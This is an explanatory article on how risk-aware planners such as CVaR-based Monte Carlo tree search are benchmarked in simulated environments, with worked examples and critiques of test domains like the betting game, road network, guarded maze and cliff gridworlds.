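# Benchmarking risk-aware planners in high-risk simulated environments: test domains, baseline planners and measures

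## What is a risk-aware planner, and what is tail risk?

A planner is an algorithm that chooses actions by simulating their possible outcomes. Most planners rank actions by their average outcome. A risk-aware planner also weighs how bad the worst outcomes could be, and may accept a lower average to make them rarer or milder. Tail risk is the risk at the bad end of the distribution of outcomes, such as the occasional episode in which a car crashes, a trader goes bankrupt or a robot falls off a ledge. Such events are too rare and too expensive to study in the real world, so researchers compare risk-aware planners in simulated environments, where a crash does no damage and an episode can run thousands of times. Researchers define some of the terms used in these comparisons differently, and some of the differences change which plan counts as best.

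### Decisions, returns and costs

Most of this work uses the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. Rigter (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, defines it by six parts: the possible states, the available actions, a probability distribution over starting states, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. For a car joining a motorway, the state might include the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, the actions might be to accelerate, hold speed or brake, and the reward might measure progress. If the planner sees only noisy observations of the state, the problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP).

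A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. An episode is one run from start to finish, and its return X is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Because the transitions are random, a policy's return varies between episodes, so each policy has a distribution of returns. The usual objective is the mean of that distribution, and Rigter notes that most MDP algorithms do not account for the variation between episodes. Some studies also track a cost C, a separate sum that counts only harm, such as one unit per collision.

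An episode can go badly because the environment is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the planner's model of the environment is wrong (epistemic uncertainty). More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. A planner that simulates with an exact copy of the test environment faces only aleatoric uncertainty.

### Planning with a simulator

For most problems of interest nobody can write down every transition probability. A simulator is enough: a program that takes a state and an action and draws a next state and a reward. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) works from such draws. It grows a tree whose root is the present state and whose branches are possible sequences of actions and their random results. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets out the four steps of the search, which repeat until the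 simulation budget runs out:

1. Select: starting at the root, the search moves down the tree, choosing an action at each state by a fixed rule, until it reaches a node with children that it has not yet explored.
2. Expand: it adds a new child there.
3. Roll out: it plays on from the new node with a simple policy, typically a random one, until the episode ends, and adds up the rewards.
4. Back up: it passes the resulting return to every node on the path and updates the statistics stored there.

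The planner then takes the best-looking action at the root, observes the state that really follows, and searches again from that state.

The most common selection rule is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced it as a way to spend simulations on promising actions without abandoning the others too early. In state s, UCT picks the action a with the largest value of

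Q(s, a) + c · √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Here Q(s, a) is the average return of the simulations that took action a in state s, N(s) counts the visits to s, and N(s, a) counts how often the search chose a there. The second term is large for actions the search has rarely tried and shrinks each time it tries them. The constant c sets the weight of this term. In their analysis, Kocsis and Szepesvári use c = √2 for a one-step problem with rewards between 0 and 1, and multiply the term by the depth for deeper trees. They proved that as the number of simulated episodes grows, the probability that the search chooses a root action with a lower mean return than the best one falls to zero.

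*Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2026) gives an example of what this leaves out. One action always returns 5, and another returns 10 or 0 with equal probability. Under UCT, both end up with a Q close to 5, and the bonus depends only on visit counts, so the rule doesn't distinguish between them. Running more simulations only brings the two values closer together. To prefer the certain 5, a planner has to store more than an average, for instance a histogram of the returns.

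Another option is to keep the planner and change the rewards. Subtracting 2 from the losing side of the coin lowers the mean of the gamble to 4, so UCT chooses the certain 5. This works well with two actions. Rigter objects that in larger problems reward design is already difficult, that a badly chosen penalty can produce irrational behaviour, and that a reward full of penalties makes it hard to tell what the algorithm is optimising. A risk measure instead expresses the attitude to risk as one explicit number.

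### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Two such measures recur throughout the literature. Both start from a tail fraction q between 0 and 1, the share of outcomes that counts as "the worst". Value-at-risk (VaR) is the outcome at the boundary of that share:

VaR_q(X) = the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) ≥ q

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of everything in the share:

CVaR_q(X) = (1/q) · ∫ VaR_u(X) du, with u running from 0 to q

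At q = 1 the CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as q approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible outcome.

In an invented example, 20 episodes have the following returns, sorted from worst to best: −40, −10, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12, 12, 13, 14, 19. Their mean is 6. At q = 0.1, the tail is the worst two episodes. The VaR is the better of the two returns, −10, and the CVaR is their average, −25. If the tail includes only a fraction of an episode, the CVaR weights that episode's return by the fraction. At q = 0.12, the tail holds 2.4 episodes, so the CVaR is (−40 − 10 + 0.4 × 2) / 2.4 = −20.5.

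If the worst episode had returned −400 instead of −40, the CVaR would fall to −205, but the VaR would still be −10 because it marks only where the tail begins. A second defect of VaR is that it is not subadditive, which means that the VaR of two risks together can be worse than the sum of their separate VaRs. For example, take two independent bets that each lose 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise pay nothing. At q = 0.05, each has a VaR of 0. A person who holds both loses at least 100 with probability of about 0.078, which exceeds q, so the VaR of the pair is −100.

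Variance is not a good substitute either, since it penalises unexpectedly good outcomes as much as unexpectedly bad ones. The coin flip between 10 and 0 is never worse than a certain 0, but a planner that maximises mean minus variance would choose the certain 0, because the coin flip scores 5 − 25 = −20. CVaR avoids both problems, which is a large part of why researchers favour it. In the original choice, it favours the certain 5 for any q below 1, as one would want from a cautious planner. The certain 5 has a CVaR of 5 at every q, while the coin flip has a CVaR of 0 for any q up to 0.5 and reaches 5 only at q = 1.

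Papers define the CVaR risk level in two ways, so the same number can mean different things. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999), whose formulas much later work cites, measures losses and writes the level as a confidence, with usual values of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. Its CVaR at 0.90 averages the worst 10 per cent of losses, which is quite cautious. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) follows that convention. Trinh and colleagues use the tail fraction itself, as does *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026), so a level of 0.9 in these papers averages the worst 90 per cent of outcomes and is nearly risk-neutral.

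Some papers also contain internal inconsistencies. Zhang and colleagues write in their introduction that a smaller level is more conservative, but later, beside a theorem, they write that a larger level is more risk-averse. Only the later statement fits their formula. Pariente and Indelman plan over costs, so larger values are worse. They define the sample estimate as the mean of the largest samples, but a few lines later they describe it as the mean of the smallest.

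From here on, q means the share of worst outcomes, whatever symbol a paper uses, and a smaller q means more caution. The worst outcomes are the lowest returns or the highest costs.

### Risk as an objective and risk as a constraint

Risk can enter a planning problem in two places. A planner may maximise a risk measure of the return itself:

maximise CVaR_q(X)

Or it may keep reward and harm apart, maximising the mean return while the tail of the cost stays within a cost budget d:

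maximise E[X] subject to CVaR_q(C) ≤ d

Trinh and colleagues work on a version of the first task, and Zhang and colleagues work on the second. The second task tightens an older formulation, the constrained MDP, which limits only the average cost. Suppose a policy incurs no cost in 99 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the remaining one. Its average cost is 1, which is within a budget of d = 2. But at q = 0.1, the limit applies to the worst tenth of its episodes, which have an average cost of 10, five times the budget.

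Planners for the two tasks behave differently even when both work as intended. A constrained planner gains nothing by reducing the tail cost further below d, so it uses any slack to increase return. A planner that maximises CVaR_q(X) ignores the better outcomes. Doubling the top 18 returns in the list above, for example, would leave the CVaR at q = 0.1 at −25. Rigter shows that several policies in one MDP can tie for the best CVaR, and proposes choosing among them by mean return. Scoring a constrained planner by the CVaR of its return, or a CVaR-maximising planner by its compliance with a budget it was not given, mostly measures the mismatch between the planner's objective and the metric.

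### Static and nested CVaR

Episodes have many steps, and CVaR can apply to them in two ways. Static CVaR first adds up the whole episode and then averages the worst fraction q of the totals. Nested CVaR, also called iterated CVaR, applies the measure afresh at every step, to values that already include the risk of everything after that step. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) writes it as

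CVaR_q[ R₀ + γ CVaR_q[ R₁ + γ CVaR_q[ R₂ + … ] ] ]

where each inner CVaR is conditional on the state that the episode has reached.

Static and nested CVaR can differ even when there are no decisions to make. Rigter describes two successive fair coin flips with four equally likely final costs, the two highest being 2 and 4. At q = 0.5, the static CVaR is the average of those two costs, 3. The nested CVaR is 4 because it is calculated from the worse outcome of each flip.

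Once there are decisions to make, the choice of plan can depend on which of the two measures is used. Gagne and Dayan (2021) show this with a small tree at q = 0.1 in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*. At the first state, A, going left gives a certain −4. Going right gives 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a second state, B. At B, going right gives a certain 0, while going left gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. In the table below, the static values for the two plans that start by going right are from Gagne and Dayan; the other entries are calculated from their probabilities.

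| Plan | Mean return | Static CVaR, q = 0.1 | Nested CVaR, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at A, left at B | 1.87 | 0.7 | −2 |
| Right at A, right at B | 1.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Left at A | −4 | −4 | −4 |

Static CVaR ranks the gamble at B above the certain 0, and nested CVaR ranks it below. The episodes that reach B are the worst tenth of all episodes starting from A. Static CVaR therefore averages over all the gamble's outcomes, which gives (0.09 × 1 − 0.01 × 2) / 0.1 = 0.7, more than the certain 0. Nested CVaR takes the worst tenth again at B, which consists entirely of the −2, and uses that −2 as the value of B when calculating CVaR at A. The plan's value is then in effect based on an outcome with a probability of one in a hundred.

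The compounding grows with the depth of the tree. Gagne and Dayan added a chain of unlikely events below B that can end in −5. The probability of reaching −5 from A is one in ten thousand (again calculated from their numbers). A planner with nested CVaR at q = 0.1 still goes left at A and takes the certain loss of 4.

The difficulty with static CVaR is that it is not time-consistent, which matters a good deal for a planner that searches again after every move. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) defines a time-consistent policy as one whose remainder is still optimal at every later stage, given what has happened so far. Suppose a planner at A adopts the best static plan, right and then left. If it reaches B and applies q = 0.1 to what remains, the gamble scores −2 against 0 for the alternative, so the planner abandons its own plan. A planner can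 restore consistency by adjusting q as the episode unfolds. In the example, q has to rise from 0.1 at A to 1 at B, because the bad luck has already occurred. Planners that keep q fixed and replan follow a course of action that is neither static nor nested.

Gagne and Dayan computed all three in a small gridworld, where leaving on the right gives a reward of 3, leaving on the left gives −2, and falling off the bottom gives −15. Every move risks a slip downwards, and moves to the right are twice as likely to slip. At q = 0.18, the static planner heads for the goal from every square, while the nested planner quits at once. The planner with a fixed q sets out for the goal but turns back after a slip.

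Nested CVaR still suits tree search, because each node's value can be computed from its children's values alone. Pariente and Indelman say they chose it because it takes less computation than the static measure. However, a CVaR computed from the total returns of evaluation episodes is static, even if the planner maximised the nested one. On the tree above, a planner that solved the nested problem perfectly would lose a comparison on static CVaR by 0 to 0.7.

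Another measure, the entropic risk measure, avoids the conflict between stages. For a return X, it is −(1/β) · ln E[exp(−βX)], where a larger β means more caution and the value approaches the mean as β approaches 0. According to *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024), it is the only risk measure that depends on the distribution of outcomes alone and breaks down exactly into step-by-step calculations. Its drawback is that its value depends on the units of reward. With β = 1, the coin flip between 10 and 0 is worth about 0.69. If all rewards are divided by ten and β stays at 1, the same gamble is worth about 0.38, or 3.8 in the old units.

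## What makes a simulated environment a fair test of tail-risk control?

If a risk-neutral planner and a risk-aware planner choose the same actions, comparing them shows nothing about risk. They will do so in any environment where the plan with the best average also has the best tail, for example because the fastest road happens to be the safest. A fair test has to make the two objectives conflict, and the conflict has to be one that a researcher can measure. In practice this comes to seven criteria:

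1. The best plan on average differs from the best plan in the tail.
2. A safer option exists, and it costs something.
3. The planner's choices, and not only chance, decide how bad the tail is.
4. The disaster is rare enough to hide in an average and common enough to count.
5. Reward and cost are not mirror images.
6. The researcher can compute the correct answer, or at least bound it.
7. The designer can vary the difficulty.

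### An example with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes. The safe route always returns 10. The short route returns 12, except that with probability p the robot falls down a staircase and the episode returns −50.

The short route's mean return is 12(1 − p) − 50p = 12 − 62p. It exceeds 10 when p is below 2/62, or about 3.2 per cent.

For the tail, take a p no larger than the tail fraction q. The worst fraction q of episodes on the short route then contains all the falls. They make up a share p/q of it, and the other episodes in it return 12. This gives

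CVaR_q = 12 − 62p/q

which exceeds 10 when p is below q × 2/62. The formula is the one for the mean with p/q in place of p, so a planner that maximises CVaR acts as if the fall were 1/q times as likely as it really is. (If p is larger than q, the tail consists entirely of falls and the CVaR is −50.) At q = 0.1 the threshold is about 0.32 per cent. The two kinds of planner therefore disagree only when p lies between about 0.32 and 3.2 per cent.

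| p | Mean, short route | CVaR at q = 0.1, short route | Best on average | Best in the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11.94 | 11.38 | Short | Short |
| 2% | 10.76 | −0.4 | Short | Safe |
| 5% | 8.90 | −19 | Safe | Safe |

At p = 5 per cent, the staircase is useless for comparing risk-aware and risk-neutral planners, even though it looks like a high-risk setting. Falls are common enough to make the average outcome poor, so both kinds of planner avoid it.

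The upper end of the window stays at 3.2 per cent whatever the value of q, and the lower end is q times that, so at q = 0.25 the window is 0.81 to 3.2 per cent. At q = 0.9 it is only 2.9 to 3.2 per cent, and a researcher who mistook 0.9 for a cautious setting would see two planners that almost always agree. The window also depends on the size of the disaster. If a fall returned −500, the window at q = 0.1 would be about 0.04 to 0.39 per cent. In general, the upper end is (g − s)/(g − b), where s is the safe return, g is the usual return on the risky route and b is the return in a disaster.

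### A conflict between the objectives, and a price for safety

Researchers often build this conflict in on purpose. *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced three toy problems in which the optimal policy changes when risk is taken into account, and kept them simple so that the learned behaviour would be easy to analyse. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) modified existing domains to make risk-averse behaviour easy to identify. *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) used a test problem similar to the two routes, in which one action always leads to a state with a stable return, while a more aggressive one may lead to a disaster state.

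A fair test needs a safe option, and taking it must lower the planner's mean return. In the two-route example, it lowers the mean return by 0.76 at p = 2 per cent. If the two routes had the same mean return, a risk-neutral planner would rank them equally and might take the safe one by chance.

Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, point out this flaw in a version of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, where landing on the right-hand side adds a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. Landing on the left can then be optimal for both the average and the tail. They fixed this by adding a further 70 for landing on the right. The worst fifth of the random reward averages about −140 (calculated from their parameters), so the right side is now worth 70 more on average and 70 less in the tail at q = 0.2. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization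 with Quantile Gradients*, still use the zero-mean version and add zero-mean noise to a pendulum task in the same way. Their results can show that a method avoids noise, but not that it gives up average return to do so, because neither task requires that trade-off.

Caution can also greatly reduce the average return. In a betting game from *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021), the most cautious play returned 10.00 in every episode, while a risk-neutral planner averaged 59.36. A gap that large makes the conflict between caution and average return easy to see in the results, though few people would want to give up that much.

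### Chance and choice

Some episodes go badly whatever the planner does. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute part of the risk to context, such as the hour of the day, which affects traffic, and use this to train on more of the dangerous conditions. In an evaluation, though, episodes with such conditions can make up the whole tail, which then excludes failures caused by the planner's own mistakes.

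Suppose a storm hits one episode in ten and takes 100 off the return on either route. With p = 2 per cent and q = 0.1, the worst tenth of episodes are exactly those with storms. The safe route has a CVaR of −90. The short route has a CVaR of −89.24, which is its ordinary mean of 10.76 less 100. The short route therefore has both the better CVaR and the better mean, and the environment no longer separates the two kinds of planner. The risk of falling is unchanged, but storm episodes fill the whole tail, and CVaR averages over the falls within them just as a risk-neutral objective would.

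A milder storm that subtracts only 1 avoids this problem, because the falls are again the worst episodes. The safe route then wins by 9 to about −1.2. Designers should keep unavoidable losses smaller than those a good planner can avoid.

### How rare the disaster should be

An average can hide a disaster when p falls within the window. If p is near the bottom of the window, the disaster creates two practical problems, one when the researcher scores the planner and one when the planner searches.

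Trinh and colleagues score each planner on batches of 200 evaluation episodes. If p, the chance of a fall in each episode, is 0.4 per cent, about 45 per cent of batches would contain no fall, and in those batches the short route would seem to return a steady 12. If p is 2 per cent, fewer than 2 per cent of batches would contain no fall.

The search has the same difficulty. A planner that simulates the short route 100 times at p = 0.4 per cent has about a two-in-three chance of sampling no falls. It would then choose the short route even with a good risk measure, because it had run too few simulations. At p = 2 per cent, the chance of sampling no falls is about 13 per cent. Near the top of the window, at p = 3 per cent, the safe route is only 0.14 worse on average, so a risk-neutral planner may choose it through estimation noise alone. For this example, a p of 1 or 2 per cent seems the most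 useful.

The objectives can conflict even when disasters are common. In one of Trinh and colleagues' environments, the risky attempt fails 60 per cent of the time, and its mean reward is attractive only because success yields 500. This tests whether a planner can forgo a large reward, but not whether it accounts for a rare loss.

### Reward and cost as separate quantities

In the two-route example, the return includes the fall. But a planner with a cost budget, like the one Zhang and colleagues built, needs a test in which reward and cost can vary independently.

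Suppose instead that the short route always earns a reward of 12 and the safe route 10, and that a fall adds a cost of 1. At p = 2 per cent, the short route has an average cost of 0.02 and a CVaR of cost, at q = 0.1, of 0.2. With a cost budget of 0.1, a planner that limits only the average cost can take the short route, but one that limits the tail cannot. With a budget of 0.3, both can take it. The test therefore distinguishes the two planners only within a certain range of budgets, as it does for p.

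Suppose that every step of a 100-step episode earns either a reward of 1 or, if there is a collision, a cost of 1. An average reward of 93 then implies an average cost of 7, so a table that reports both gives the same information twice. A planner that is simply better at searching will have a higher reward and a lower cost, but this does not show that it manages a trade-off between them well. The same problem affects some of the traffic results discussed later.

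### A correct answer to compare with

Ranking planners against each other doesn't show how close any of them came to the best possible plan. In small environments, researchers can compute the answer exactly. Trinh and colleagues do this where possible and report the gap between the exact nested CVaR at the starting state and the planner's own estimate of it.

Exact answers soon require too much computation as environments grow. Rigter and colleagues used a near-exact method, approximate value iteration, as a reference in their betting game. It took about 8,600 seconds to converge, while their tree search needed about 79 seconds per episode at q = 0.2. The reference reached a CVaR of 20.77 and the tree search 20.09, each with a standard error of about 1, so the search had little room to improve. Their second environment, a road network, was too large for the reference method, so they could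 only compare methods with each other, which doesn't show how far any of them fell short of the best possible plan. At q = 0.2 their planner reached a CVaR of 27.76, against 24.70 for the best alternative set to the same q. At q = 0.03 a trained policy did slightly better than their planner, with 23.92 against 23.51.

When nobody can compute the best achievable CVaR, bounds on it may still help. The CVaR of any policy, including one that does nothing, is a lower bound, a fact that Mead and colleagues use in their training method. The best mean return is an upper bound, because a policy's CVaR never exceeds its mean. In the two-route example at p = 2 per cent, the bounds are 10 and 10.76, which nearly determine the answer. In the betting game, they are 10 and about 59, too far apart to help much in estimating the true value of about 21.

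### Varying the difficulty

Testing a planner at several settings shows where it starts to fail and whether it fails gradually, whereas a single setting shows only whether it passes. In the two-route example, the settings that can be varied include the probability of the fall, its severity, and the number of steps between the choice of route and the staircase, which determines how deep the planner must search.

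Mead and colleagues made an existing maze harder by moving the goal. This shortened the risky route through a guarded zone from 9 steps to 6 and lengthened the safe detour from 11 to 14, so a method is more likely to settle on the shortcut and never discover the detour. They also corrected a second maze, in which the penalty for each step stopped after 32 steps. Under that rule, wandering without ever reaching the goal had a better tail than taking the shortcut, so a method was less likely to settle on the shortcut.

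A test should ideally change one thing at a time. Moving the goal in the first maze made the safe path harder to find, but it also raised the extra cost of that path from 2 to 8, because each step has a cost of 1. If a method fails after the move, either change could be the cause.

### Are such environments built for risk-aware methods to win?

The risk-neutral baselines are largely set up to lose on CVaR. Trinh and colleagues say that they designed their five benchmarks so that the best action on average differs from the best action for CVaR, and that each contains a modest safe option and a risky one with an attractive mean. All their baselines are risk-neutral, so the better a baseline plans, the more reliably it chooses the risky option and loses on CVaR. At p = 2 per cent, for example, a flawless risk-neutral planner takes the short route and scores −0.4 on CVaR, against 10 for the safe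 route.

The designer can also influence the result by choosing the tail fraction, q. Trinh and colleagues tuned their own planners over tail fractions of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25, and chose 0.05 in two environments and 0.25 in the other three. In the two-route example with p = 0.5 per cent, CVaR favours the safe route at q = 0.1 and the short route at q = 0.25, so the choice of q can create or remove the conflict. A researcher can avoid suspicion by fixing q before running anything, or by reporting every value tried.

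These environments test whether a planner's risk control works, not whether it is useful. Testing whether a planner responds to the tail requires an environment where responding makes a difference. Otherwise, a planner with a broken risk measure would score as well as one with a working measure.

Risk-aware methods aren't guaranteed to pass these tests either, and some fail badly. Mead and colleagues ran a CVaR version of PPO, a standard algorithm for training a policy over many episodes, six times in their second maze. Two runs found the safe path, one settled on the risky shortcut and three never learned to reach the goal. In the maze that Luo and Delage used, a basic method for training on CVaR failed to learn a reasonable policy. These are trained policies, not planners that search before each move, but a planner can also have the right objective and fail to find the right plan.

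The reply therefore supports claims about mechanism but not claims about usefulness. A win at p = 2 per cent shows that a planner can trade average return for a better tail. It doesn't show how many real decisions fall inside the window. Outside it, the risk-aware planner makes the same choice as the ordinary one, perhaps with more computation. Luo and Delage call the design of environments with well-defined and practically relevant risk-averse objectives a research problem in itself. They left out two simulated walking robots that earlier work had used, because a policy could earn high returns while wandering near its starting point, which made it unclear what risk-averse behaviour would mean there. Leaving them out is sensible in a test of mechanism, but it means the evidence comes from tasks where caution has an unusually clear meaning.

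### Cases where caution is wasteful

If every test case rewards caution, a program that always picks the safest option will score best without any planning. The table gives the CVaR at q = 0.1 for three such decision rules in the two-route example.

| Rule | p = 0.1% | p = 2% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the mean | 11.38 | −0.4 | 10 |
| Always take the safe route | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Maximise CVaR at q = 0.1 | 11.38 | 10 | 10 |

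Only the case with p = 0.1 per cent identifies the program that is always cautious. A benchmark without such a case can't distinguish a planner that weighs risk from one that always avoids it.

Mead and colleagues apply a similar standard to a single environment, which should allow some policy to do better in the tail than doing nothing. Whether it does can depend on q. In the betting game of Rigter and colleagues, the reference method at q = 0.03 returned exactly 10 in every episode, the same as never betting. At q = 0.2 it reached a CVaR of 20.77, about twice that amount. Methods can also be too cautious in practice. When Mead and colleagues trained a basic CVaR method on their own version of the game, it converged on betting nothing, although better policies were available.

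Two options are too few to test how cautious a planner is. At p = 2 per cent the safe route is best for every q below 0.62, so planners set to q = 0.01 and q = 0.5 should both choose it. *ACReL* (2021) reports a case of this in a grid with a lava cliff, where the best path was the same at q = 0.04 and q = 0.01 because the probability of a random slip was only 0.05. It helps to add an intermediate route, such as one that returns 10.5, or 8 with probability 2 per cent. The safe route is then best for q below 0.1, the intermediate route for q between 0.1 and about 0.79, and the short route above that. At q = 0.25 the intermediate route has a CVaR of 10.3, so a planner that still chooses the safe route gets a lower return both on average and in the tail.

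## Which small environments are used, and do they pass that test?

Trinh and colleagues test their planners in five small environments, and Zhang and colleagues use a sixth before moving on to traffic. Three of the five adapt older problems: a betting game, a road network and a maze with a guard. The adaptations changed both the rules and the numbers, and in the road network the new numbers removed the temptation that was central to the original. The averages and tail values below are calculated from the published parameters unless credited to a study.

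### The Betting Game

The betting game comes from Bäuerle and Ott's *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (2011), and Rigter and colleagues adapted it in 2021. The player starts with 10 and plays six rounds. In each round, the player stakes 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10, up to the money they have, and wins or loses that amount. The return is the money left at the end, and the disaster is bankruptcy.

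In the 2021 version, the player does not know its chance of winning, which is drawn for each episode from a beta distribution with parameters 10/11 and 1/11. The mean chance is about 0.91, but in about 7 per cent of episodes the player is more likely to lose a round than win it. The player has to estimate its chance from its results. A loss in the first round lowers the estimate for the next round from 0.91 to 0.45.

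A planner that stakes 10 whenever it can averages about 59.5, close to the published average of the risk-neutral planner. It wins all six rounds in about 80 per cent of episodes and goes bankrupt in about 11 per cent. At q = 0.03 its tail consists entirely of bankruptcies, so never betting is better. At q = 0.2 the best plan lies between these two, with an average return about 15 lower and a tail return about 4 higher. This version does well on the first three criteria because the objectives conflict, safer play lowers the average return, and the player can always refuse to bet.

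Trinh and colleagues cite the same origin but use different rules. In each round, the player bets a multiple of one eighth of its bankroll. The game ends after six rounds, or earlier if the bankroll reaches zero or a maximum. They do not state the chance of winning, and whether the game is a fair test depends on it.

Suppose that bets pay even money, and ignore the maximum. A risk-neutral planner stakes everything if the chance ℓ of losing a round is below 50 per cent. Now take nested CVaR at q = 0.25, the setting that Trinh and colleagues use here. If ℓ is below q, the worst quarter of outcomes contains all the losses, and a stake of 1 has a CVaR of

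1 − 2ℓ/q

which is positive only when ℓ is below 12.5 per cent. Gains and losses both grow in proportion to the stake, so the risk-aware planner stakes everything below that level and nothing above it. The nine possible stakes reduce to two, and the planners disagree only if ℓ lies between 12.5 and 50 per cent.

The game may not lie in that window. If it did, betting the whole bankroll once per episode would bankrupt the risk-neutral planners in at least 25 of every 200 evaluation episodes, but they went bankrupt in only 21 to 23. Either the odds are too favourable for a conflict, or these planners did not bet everything, perhaps because the maximum made smaller bets sensible.

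### The road network

In a navigation problem that Rigter and colleagues introduced in 2021, a car crosses a small map to a destination. Each stretch of road is a highway, main road, street or lane, and takes a random time to drive. The planner receives a reward of 80 for arriving, minus the time taken. The disaster is a very slow stretch, which is worst on the highway. As in their betting game, the planner is not given the probabilities of these outcomes and has to learn them. Its starting belief gives a slow stretch an average probability of 1/6, and a fast or a medium one 5/12 each.

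Trinh and colleagues' version, called Autonomous Vehicle, keeps the four types of road but changes the costs and fixes their probabilities at 0.4 for the small cost, 0.2 for the medium and 0.4 for the large. The table compares the two versions for a single stretch. Lower numbers are better, and the tail is the worst fifth of outcomes.

| Road | Times, 2021 | Mean | Tail | Costs, adapted | Mean | Tail |
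|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1, 2, 18 | 4.25 | 15.3 | 1, 2, 10 | 4.8 | 10 |
| Main road | 2, 4, 13 | 4.67 | 11.5 | 3, 4, 7 | 4.8 | 7 |
| Street | 4, 5, 11 | 5.58 | 10.0 | 2, 3, 5 | 3.4 | 5 |
| Lane | 7, 7, 8 | 7.17 | 7.8 | 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 |

In the 2021 version, the roads with shorter average travel times have worse tails, so choosing a safer road always means a longer trip on average. The planner can also revise its choice of road during the trip. After one slow stretch of highway, its estimate of the chance of another rises from 17 to 41 per cent, and the expected time for the next stretch rises from 4.25 to about 8.3, longer than a lane would take.

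In the adapted version the highway has the worst tail and ties for the worst mean, so neither a risk-neutral nor a risk-averse planner has a reason to take it. The large penalty has a probability of 0.4, which is too high to fit Trinh and colleagues' description of the fast roads as usually low-cost with a risk of rare and extreme penalties. The main road is worse than the street in all three outcomes. The highway costs 1 less than the street when the outcome is small or medium and 5 more when it is large, so it has a lower average cost only if the large outcome has a probability below 1/6. The environment would be a good test if that probability were 5 per cent and the other two outcomes kept their present ratio. The highway would then average about 1.8, the street 2.5 and the lane 4, but the worst twentieth of highway trips would still cost 10.

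The remaining conflict, between street and lane, is milder. The street's return is 0.6 higher on average and 1 lower in the tail. The published results suggest that the planners were in practice choosing between these two. The risk-neutral planners met the catastrophic outcome in about 3 of 200 episodes, whereas taking a single stretch of highway in each episode would have produced it in about 80. Their CVaR was about −31.7, close to the −31.1 that seven stretches of street, the most the horizon allows, would give at q = 0.05. The best risk-aware score was about −28.2, and seven lanes return exactly −28. The environment therefore tests whether a planner will accept a slightly lower average return to avoid ordinary variation, and hardly tests whether it avoids a rare disaster.

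### The Guarded Maze

The maze comes from Greenberg and colleagues' 2022 work on risk-averse learning. A short path to the goal passes a guard, and a longer path avoids him. In the version that Trinh and colleagues use, each step gives a reward of −1, and the guard's cell gives a random reward of −60, −30, 0, 30 or 60. The disaster is a severe negative reward from the guard.

Trinh and colleagues write that the reward follows a normal distribution but do not give its spread. They probably used a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 30, rounded rewards to the nearest of the five values, and counted both −30 and −60 as severe. These settings would give a negative reward in 31 per cent of visits, which is consistent with their risk-neutral planners meeting a severe outcome in 30 to 31 per cent of episodes.

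On this reading, the guard's average reward is zero, so the short path is better on average by the number of steps it saves. In the maze that Mead and colleagues later modified, it saved 2 steps. At q = 0.25, the worst quarter of the guard's rewards averages about −38. The objectives clearly conflict, and the safe path is only slightly worse on average.

The disaster is common, however, and a windfall of the same size is equally common. A planner that penalised variance would avoid the guard as readily as one that maximised CVaR, so the maze cannot show that a planner responds specifically to the bad tail. A guard who usually does nothing and occasionally takes 60 would better distinguish the two planners. The CVaR returns published for this maze lie between −0.14 and −0.04, although each step has a reward of −1, so the experiment must have rescaled the rewards or used different ones.

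### Cliff gridworlds

The best-known predecessor of the cliff grids is Cliff Walking, an example in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the learner back to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge. Movement is deterministic, and the danger comes only from the random moves a learner makes to explore. A planner that searches first and then executes its plan exactly can follow the edge safely, so the original grid does not test how a planner handles risk.

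Later designers added chance to the agent's movement. The agent can slip in Gagne and Dayan's grid and on the lava cliff in *ACReL*. In Risky Shortcut Gridworld, for which Trinh and colleagues name no source, wind has a 2 per cent chance of dragging the agent downhill in a windy cell. The reward is −1 for an ordinary step, 5 for reaching the goal and −20 for a fall. An episode lasts at most 32 steps.

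The risk-neutral planners fell in about 8 of 200 episodes, or 4 per cent. That fits a shortcut with two windy cells, since 1 − 0.98² is 3.96 per cent. The planners that avoided the cliff had a CVaR of exactly 0, which implies a safe route of five or six steps. The shortcut probably saves two steps, because the lengths of routes between the same two grid cells always differ by an even number.

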